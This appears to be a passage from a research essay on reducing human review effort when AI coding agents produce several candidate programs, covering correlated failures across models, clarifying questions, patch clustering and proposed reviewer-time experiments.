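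*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, and most were very reliable. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of a million further tests, including two tests on which eight versions failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

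About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Knight and Leveson used a specification that had already gone through an earlier experiment, and they did not think its wording caused the shared faults. People who work separately can therefore make the same mistake even when the request is clear.

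In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

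The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. The points (0,0), (4,0) and (2,1) fit inside a circle of radius 2, while the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the given radius is 2.2, a correct program returns yes and a program with this mistake returns no. This input would make a good question for a person if at least one candidate gets it right.

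Of the 48 programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment, 27 never failed, so a group of three would usually have contained at least one that never failed. When every possible group of three voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very poor program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because a majority of their members made the same mistake.

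### How much a mixed pool adds

The Knight–Leveson task is a single specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 contest-style problems, 12 models and five programming languages. Majority voting among groups of three and five programs achieved 43% and 44% of the reliability improvement it would have achieved if failures were independent. Groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%.

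These figures probably understate how much mixed pools help when a person answers questions to select a program. A vote fails if most programs share a mistake, but a person's correct answers can pick out the right program even if the pool contains only one. Ron and colleagues also mention earlier work in which sampling from several models solved more tasks than sampling from one.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, used a measure closer to what a pool needs, counting a pair of programs as failing a test only if both failed it. They generated programs for three contest problems using 14 models, four programming languages and several temperatures, and compared them with programs people had submitted before language models were in common use.

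Raising the temperature to 1.5 helped on two of the problems, where pairs of AI programs then failed 3.5 and 4.7 times less often than single programs. The high temperature also produced many more programs that didn't work at all, and on one of these problems the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 to 1,964. On the third problem, temperature made almost no difference. Pairs failed only about 1.15 times less often, which means that when one program failed a test, the second also failed it about 87% of the time. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble with requirements such as the exact layout of the output. A person could easily correct the layout, but a question that listed the candidates' outputs would often have had no correct option.

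Pairing a human program with an AI program worked better on that third problem, where failures fell by a factor of 8.2 at every temperature. Writing a second program by hand would defeat the purpose of the procedure, but some projects already have a human-written program, such as an old version that the new code will replace. Pairing programs in different languages also reduced shared failures in many cases, particularly with C++ and Java. Almeida and colleagues report improvements of up to a factor of 44,000 for some of these pairs. The very large improvements come from groups of almost perfect programs, where they caution that a single remaining fault can dominate the result.

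In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested deliberately unclear requests, which none of the experiments above used. They built a benchmark called Orchid by rewriting clear programming tasks to have more than one reading. One task asks for the removal of "duplicate occurrences", which could mean behaviour A or behaviour C. They sampled five programs from each model and measured the share of program pairs that gave different results on at least one test. The figures below are for the tasks whose wording human experts had checked.

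| Source of the programs | Tasks from | Clear request | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | HumanEval | 14.1% | 28.3% |
| Five models together | HumanEval | 30.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4 alone | BigCodeBench | 22.8% | 31.4% |
| Five models together | BigCodeBench | 51.0% | 57.3% |

Mixing models produced more disagreement on both sets of tasks, and so more chances to ask a question, but most of that disagreement was present even when the request was clear. It came from ordinary mistakes, and one of the five models, CodeLlama, solved only 6% of the clear BigCodeBench tasks. Ambiguity raised disagreement by only about six percentage points in the mixed pools, compared with 9 to 14 for GPT-4 alone. Disagreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a request is unclear. Answering the resulting questions would still remove faulty programs, but it could take many answers to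 remove mistakes that a better model would not have made.

Yang and colleagues count two programs as different only if one passes a test that the other fails. Two programs that fail the same tests with different outputs count as alike, so the true rates of disagreement are probably higher. The models in the study are also old, and current ones make far fewer ordinary mistakes.

### Constructing a disagreement

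A tool can ask a model what the request leaves open instead of waiting for candidates to disagree, but this is hard to do well. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted information from 419 contest tasks and checked whether six models asked for it. Models that were good at writing code were not necessarily good at asking the right question, and all did much worse when a request had several gaps. When Yang and colleagues asked models whether a request was ambiguous, only about half of the requests the models flagged were ambiguous, the same share as if they had flagged every request.

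Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, proposes a way to turn such lists into concrete questions. The method works as follows:

1. A model reads the request and lists the points it leaves open.
2. For each point, the model writes two throwaway programs that should differ only on that point, together with an input.
3. The computer runs both programs on the input. If the outputs are the same, the model tries again.
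4. The person sees the input and both results, and chooses one.
5. The tool saves the point, the input and the chosen result as a *decision pin*. It adds the pin to later prompts and also runs it as a test.

One open point for a function that computes the volume of a sphere is how it should handle a negative radius. Both throwaway programs return the same volume for a radius of 3.5, so that input doesn't help the person choose between them. For a radius of −2, one raises an error and the other returns −33.51, so the person can choose between the two behaviors.

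This could have helped the person with the thermometer even if all eight candidates had kept first occurrences. If the model listed the question "Do repeats have to be next to each other?", it would write one program that removes only neighbouring repeats and another that removes all of them. On [1,2,1], the first would return [1,2,1] and the second [1,2]. The approach helps only if the model lists that question, because the person never sees the ones it leaves out.

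To test the method, Mitsui started with 125 MBPP problems and had Claude Sonnet 5 draft a version of each that left one decision open. After automatic checks and a review, 40 tasks remained. Each has two reference programs that should differ only on that decision, so running both on an input shows whether the decision changes the output. Three models wrote 600 sets of ordinary tests for these tasks, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that separated the two programs. Code could pass every test in those sets under either choice.

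Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each found a separating input for 37 of the 40 tasks. Without the throwaway programs, one model would have reached 31 and the other 36, so running the contrast made a large difference for only one of them. A few of the inputs then turned out to be unusable:

- In one task, both reference programs raised an error, only of different types, and the comparison treated all errors as the same. This affected both models.
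- In another, Claude Sonnet 5 had found a good input while listing the open points, but the software did not save it.
- In a third, Claude Sonnet 5's input separated the reference programs only because one of them contained an unrelated bug.

That left usable pins for 34 tasks (85%) with Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 (90%) with GPT-5.5. A model drafted the tasks, so they contain decisions that a model can recognise as open, which may partly explain the high rates. People may care about other decisions.

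Mitsui also ran the pins on 703 programs that the models had written without seeing the pins. The pins and the benchmark's own inputs classified 96–97% of these programs the same way. One exception shows that two contrasting programs can miss a reading of the task, just as a pool can. The task was to reverse the digits of a number, and ten programs handled negative numbers in a way that neither reference program did. On the benchmark's input, −9, their output was the same as that of one reference. The pin used a different input and correctly classified them as matching neither. In another task, a pin required an error for negative numbers, and four programs passed because they happened to crash.

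When the prompt included a pin, the new program gave the chosen result on the pinned input in all 210 attempts, though the prompt had stated that result. On other inputs, pins worked no better than a written rule that said exactly when it applied. The advantage of pins is that a computer can run them. In one case, a general rule that invalid input must raise an error led both models to reject 3.5, which an earlier decision had allowed. Each model was asked five times to compare the rules and never detected the conflict, but running the saved input exposed it immediately.

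No people answered questions in these experiments. Mitsui did not measure how long people take to choose between two results, how often they choose wrongly, or whether saved pins reduce work over time. The number of questions could be a problem, because only 37–40% of the points that passed the check in step 3 concerned the decision built into the task. Some of the others may be worth asking about, but a person would have to look at all of them to find out.

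## How much review effort is saved

Researchers usually report the savings from this procedure as a number of patches or questions, because both are easy to count. What matters to the reviewer is time, which has three parts:

effort = time answering questions + time reading representatives + time repairing errors the review missed.

The number of questions asked or programs discarded can be a poor guide to total review effort. Ten questions about short lists may take less time to answer than one question about a database. Discarding seven nearly identical programs saves little time if the reviewer would only have skimmed them.

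Elapsed time is also a poor measure of review effort, because a change can wait three days for a reviewer who then spends ten minutes on it. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) measures review efficiency as the number of days from the creation of a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines of code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that an automated reviewer cut the median elapsed review time by 35% compared with human review. It also reports that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" lower, which can't be literally true because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The tool handled only changes it judged to be low-risk, and much of the difference came from shorter queues, so these figures don't measure how much reading time reviewers saved.

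### A worked example

Suppose that reading and checking one program takes 10 minutes and answering one question takes 1 minute. With these invented times, the totals for the eight candidates that remove duplicates from a list are as follows.

| What the person does | Questions answered | Programs read | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every candidate | 0 | 8 | 80 minutes |
| Reads one representative of each cluster | 0 | 4 | 40 minutes |
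| Answers the question about [3,1,3,2], then reads the surviving representative | 1 | 1 | 11 minutes |
| Reads one candidate without any selection | 0 | 1 | 10 minutes |

Asking the question saves 69 minutes compared with reading every candidate, but most developers ask for one program and read only that. The procedure takes a minute longer than this but makes the program they read more likely to be correct. The person with the browsing history wants behaviour B, which a randomly chosen candidate has only a quarter of the time. After they answer the question, the program they read is certain to have behaviour B on the inputs tried.

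Starting with a correct program more often can save time later. Suppose the reviewer always notices a wrong program and explains the problem, and the model's second attempt is always right. Without the procedure, review takes 10 minutes if the first program is right, which happens a quarter of the time, and 20 minutes otherwise. The average is 17.5 minutes, compared with 11 with the procedure. If the model's first program were right 90% of the time, the average without the procedure would also be 11 minutes, and the procedure would save no time. The procedure therefore saves the most time on requests that the model often misreads, provided that the pool also contains a correct reading.

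Errors that the reviewer misses take up more time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed 15 changes written by a coding agent and found none ready to merge. METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimates that fixing each change would take 42 minutes on average. If a missed error takes that long to fix, a one-minute question is worth asking whenever it lowers the chance of missing one by more than 1 in 42, or about 2.4 percentage points. An error that reaches customers could be far worse than 42 minutes of extra work.

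The assumed minute per question is realistic, since participants in the Socrates study took 48 seconds on average. Ten minutes is too long for reviewing a short function. In TiCoder's user study, programmers who weren't asked questions spent just over a minute on each program. When a program takes a minute to read, answering a question takes about as long as reading another candidate. Questions can save more time on longer programs, but those are also harder to run on chosen inputs.

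### Fewer patches to read: xTestCluster

Automated program repair provides the most direct measurement of how much clustering reduces the number of programs to read. Martinez, Kechagia and colleagues (2022), in *Test-based Patch Clustering for Automatically-Generated Patches Assessment*, collected 1,910 plausible patches that 25 repair tools had produced for bugs in Java projects. Earlier studies had labelled 679 of them correct and 1,231 incorrect. Martinez and colleagues' tool, xTestCluster, works as follows:

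1. Two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, write tests for each patched version of the program, with a limit of 60 seconds. The tests record what that version does, whether or not it is right.
2. xTestCluster runs every test on every patched version, so a test written for one patch can fail on another that behaves differently.
3. It puts patches in the same cluster if they fail the same tests with the same error messages. Patches that pass every test also form a cluster.
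4. It selects one patch from each cluster for the reviewer.

After removing duplicates and bugs with fewer than two usable patches, Martinez and colleagues had 139 bugs left. For 71 of them, all the patches ended up in one cluster. The other 68 had a median of eight patches each, and for these the reduction was

(number of patches − number of clusters) / number of patches.

The median reduction was 50% and the mean was 44.67%. In one case, 17 patches formed three clusters, one of which contained only correct patches. For 14 bugs there was no reduction because each patch formed its own cluster, although ten of these bugs had only two patches.

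Going from eight patches to four corresponds to the step from 80 minutes to 40 in the worked example. The step from 40 minutes to 11 requires an answer from the reviewer, which xTestCluster doesn't collect. Its tests could serve as questions, since each test that separates two clusters shows an input on which they differ, but Martinez and colleagues did not measure how many clusters the answers would eliminate.

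The reduction is also a flawed measure of success, because it rises when the tests miss a difference between patches. A tool that put every patch for a bug in one cluster would get the largest possible reduction, even if half the patches were wrong. So it matters how often xTestCluster put correct and incorrect patches in the same cluster. The last column of this table gives the published figures for all 139 bugs minus those for the 68 bugs.

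| Patches for the bug | All bugs | Several clusters | One cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 32 | 3 | 29 |
| All incorrect | 42 | 26 | 16 |
| Both kinds, in separate clusters | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Both kinds, with at least one mixed cluster | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 139 | 68 | 71 |

Martinez and colleagues report that the tool separated correct from incorrect patches for 15 of 39 bugs, or 38%. That figure leaves out 26 bugs for which the tool put all the correct and incorrect patches in one cluster. Including those bugs lowers the rate to 15 of 65, or 23%. Another 26 bugs had several clusters but only incorrect patches, so a reviewer could have read every cluster's representative without finding a patch to accept.

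If a cluster mixes correct and incorrect patches, the reviewer sees a correct one only if it is chosen to represent the cluster. Martinez and colleagues tried choosing the patch that changed the fewest lines. In 13 of the 27 mixed clusters, all the shortest patches were correct. In eight others, correct and incorrect patches tied for shortest. The researchers conclude that this rule is comparable to random choice, which found a correct patch 50% of the time. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because the proportions they give for the ties imply that choosing randomly among the shortest patches would have found a correct one in about 18 of the 27 clusters (two-thirds). However, 27 clusters are too few to establish that the rule is better.

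No reviewer took part in this evaluation, so nobody knows how much time the 50% reduction would save. It would probably save less than half, because patches in the same cluster often resemble one another, and a reviewer who has understood one can read the next quickly. In the case with 17 patches, for example, some of the correct ones differed only in how they arranged the same check. Clustering leaves the reviewer with the patches that differ most from one another, which take the longest to read.

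### How people read groups of programs

Teachers face a similar problem when thousands of students submit programs for the same exercise. Glassman, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *OverCode*, built a tool that groups such programs and tested it with people. OverCode works on programs that have already passed the exercise's tests, which clustering by output would put in one large cluster. It needs a finer way of grouping them:

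1. It runs each program on a test input and records the series of values that each variable takes.
2. If variables in different programs take the same series of values, it gives them all the same name, choosing the one students used most often.
3. It standardises the formatting and groups programs that consist of the same lines of code, in any order.

OverCode would put `with_set` and `with_list` in separate groups because their lines differ, even though both return the same result for every list of numbers. A teacher can therefore read each OverCode group as one program, while a cluster based on outputs may contain completely different code.

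In two studies, each with 12 current or potential teaching assistants, participants spent up to 15 minutes with OverCode and up to 15 with a plain page that listed all the programs in random order. In the first study, they wrote a forum post about good and bad solutions. They found OverCode easier to use and less overwhelming. In the second, a new group identified the five most common strategies and clicked on each program after reading it.

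The benefit depended on the exercise. For a simple one about computing powers, the largest group contained 1,534 programs, and reading its representative covered more than 30% of the submissions. For a harder one about derivatives of polynomials, the largest group had only 22 of 1,433 programs, and 959 programs were each alone in a group. Participants could merge groups by adding rules that declared small differences unimportant, such as the difference between `result*base` and `base*result`. With an average of 4.5 rules, they covered more than ten times as many solutions to the harder exercise as with the plain list. Their comments also applied to significantly more students' programs on that exercise, but not on the other two.

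These results are good evidence that grouping helps people survey many programs, but surveying is a different task from deciding whether to accept one. Everyone had the same 15 minutes, so the studies measured how much people covered, not how much time grouping saved. On the simplest exercise, some participants using the plain list read as many as 90 programs, about ten seconds each. Nobody could verify unfamiliar code at that speed, but someone comparing several short candidates may be able to dismiss most of them that quickly, without answering any questions.

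### Changes in large codebases

A change to a large application is a less favourable case than eight versions of a short function, because it is longer, harder to run and harder to describe as an input with an output. There are still plenty of differences to ask about. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, compare agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the tests, with the human patches for the same issues. Both models found a functional difference in 57% of the agents' patches, and the share was above half for every agent model. About a third of the patches differed in standard behaviour, a third differed in unusual cases, and a fifth left out something the human patch did.

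The 57% comes from models reading the code, so it is weaker evidence than PatchDiff's 29.6%, which came from running tests. Such differences make good questions, but someone has to resolve each one. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions against counting every discrepancy as an error, and most of the discrepancies inspected in the PatchDiff study remained undecided. A question in a large project may therefore take much longer than a minute to answer, and the person answering may need to consult someone else.

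A reviewer still has to read the surviving patch, and agents' patches tend to be long. For every model Wang and colleagues examined, more than 15% of the successful patches were over 1.5 times as long as the human ones. Among patches longer than the human version, the two judging models attributed the extra length to wordy code in about 60% of cases and found changes beyond what the issue required in 50–65%. Selecting a patch by its outputs doesn't shorten it, but a tool could select the shortest patch within each cluster.

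Reviewers already have trouble with the amount of code. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. The median respondent spent 6–10 hours a week on review. Nearly half said changes were too large at least half the time, and 60% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 13% said it happened less. Among reviewers, 40% reported an increase in subtly incorrect code and 26% reported a decrease. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke mail viewing for nearly everyone, which the team realised only after merging it. Running the old and new versions on ordinary mail might have revealed this, if the comparison had included the viewing screen.

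The time a team can save also depends on whether anyone reads the code now. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes in their sample of GitHub projects had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards the rate for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%. They warn that the direction of some trends depends on choices in the analysis, such as whether to count the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), by contrast, reports that review in open-source AI projects generally becomes rarer as signs of automation increase. If nobody would have read a change, there is no review time to save, and every question adds work that only a reduction in errors can justify.

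#### Where questions fit current practice

The best argument for using questions in large projects is that reviewers increasingly worry about intent. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and purpose, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change solved the right problem. A question about a distinguishing input addresses that concern directly. The author of the change could answer it before anyone else starts reviewing. This would move work from reviewers to authors and tools, which developers rated as one of the most helpful strategies. The reviewer would then receive the inputs and answers along with the code.

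A survey of 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that reviewers would value distinguishing inputs. When approving AI-written changes, 55.2% considered their own reasoning through critical cases sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes, and they relied less on test coverage. Distinguishing inputs could supply some of those critical cases. But 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if doubts remained, compared with 19.4% for human-written changes, so a tool that exposes more differences could also lead to more rejections and longer discussions.

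Review has purposes besides choosing the right behaviour. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people, unlike AI reviewers, often commented on understanding, testing and sharing knowledge. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". Someone who answers two questions and approves a patch saves time partly by giving up that understanding, and may have to gain it later when the code breaks.

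### What outputs do not show

Two programs can return the same outputs on every input and still differ in ways that matter to a reviewer.

| Property | Example of two candidates with the same outputs | What would show the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | One uses the project's existing date parser, and the other contains a new copy of it | Reading the code or searching the project for similar code |
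| Security | Both accept only the right password, but one stores it unencrypted | Inspecting the code or the stored data |
| Performance | `with_set` and `with_list` agree on short lists, but one is far slower on long ones | Timing both on a long list |
| Side effects | Both confirm an order, but one sends the customer two emails | Recording messages, files and database changes |

A tool that measures more than return values can detect differences in performance and side effects and use them to choose within a cluster. If two candidates behave alike but one is much faster, the tool probably doesn't need to ask the reviewer to choose. Security weaknesses are harder to detect because an attack may depend on an input that no generator tries, and some weaknesses, such as a password written into the code, have no effect on ordinary runs. People can also miss them. Rahman and colleagues cite an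 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants worked on security-related tasks, and those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

Maintainability depends on the code and the project around it, so running the code cannot measure it. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compared the new functions in each change with those already in the project, and scored the change by its closest match. In the one project analysed this way, the average redundancy score was 1.87 times as high for agents' changes as for human ones. Redundant code is harder to maintain because someone fixing a bug may miss one of the copies. Reviewers did not seem to mind the redundancy. Across a larger set of projects, their comments on agents' changes were more neutral or positive than those on human changes.

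Code can also produce correct output while breaking an explicit rule. In OverCode's exercise on computing powers, students had to multiply repeatedly in a loop, but some used Python's built-in power operator and still passed the tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem in larger projects. Each task has a bug, an engineering requirement and two reference patches. Both patches fix the bug, but only one meets the requirement.

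In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also rejected 32% of the human-written patches that the projects had accepted. Even with an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project and failure to fix the issue. Distinguishing inputs could help with the last two, but not with code quality, which the maintainer would still have to judge by reading the patch.

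The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Current models probably do better. As models make fewer behavioural errors, a larger share of review time goes to qualities that outputs can't show, so questions can save less of it.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies timed developers as they took real changes from a pool of candidates to code they were willing to keep. TiCoder's study comes closest, but its tasks were short functions and its 15 participants worked from someone else's description. A suitable experiment would use issues from projects the participants know, generate one pool for each issue, and randomly assign each participant to one of four conditions:

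1. They read one candidate chosen at random.
2. They read one candidate chosen automatically, for example from the largest cluster.
3. They read a representative of every cluster.
4. They answer questions and then read the surviving representative.

Comparing conditions 1 and 4 would measure the total benefit over ordinary practice. Comparing conditions 2 and 4 would show how much of that benefit comes from the person's answers rather than automatic selection. Participants in every condition should be free to run the code, edit it or ask the model for another attempt. Pools should lack a correct candidate about as often as they do in normal use, because a procedure that looks fast when there is a correct candidate may waste time when there isn't.

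A study should measure the time participants spend answering questions, reading, setting up the software and repairing the code until they accept it. It should record time spent waiting for builds separately, since a developer can do something else meanwhile. Afterwards, maintainers who don't know which condition the code came from should check the accepted code for errors and quality problems, and the total should include the time needed to fix them. It would also help to ask participants after a few weeks of use whether they still accept the code, because people sometimes discover what they wanted only when the program does something else.

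Measuring review time matters because impressions can be wrong. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster, yet people who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. They may have adopted it because they had more to review. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced open-source developers down, which surprised METR's own researchers.

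The experiment would have to be fairly large. If reviewers accept a faulty change 30% of the time in one condition and 20% in another, detecting that difference with the usual 80% probability takes about 290 independent reviews per condition, or 1,160 for four conditions. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 390 hours, which is what 40 to 65 developers together spend on review in a week at the company Newman and colleagues studied.
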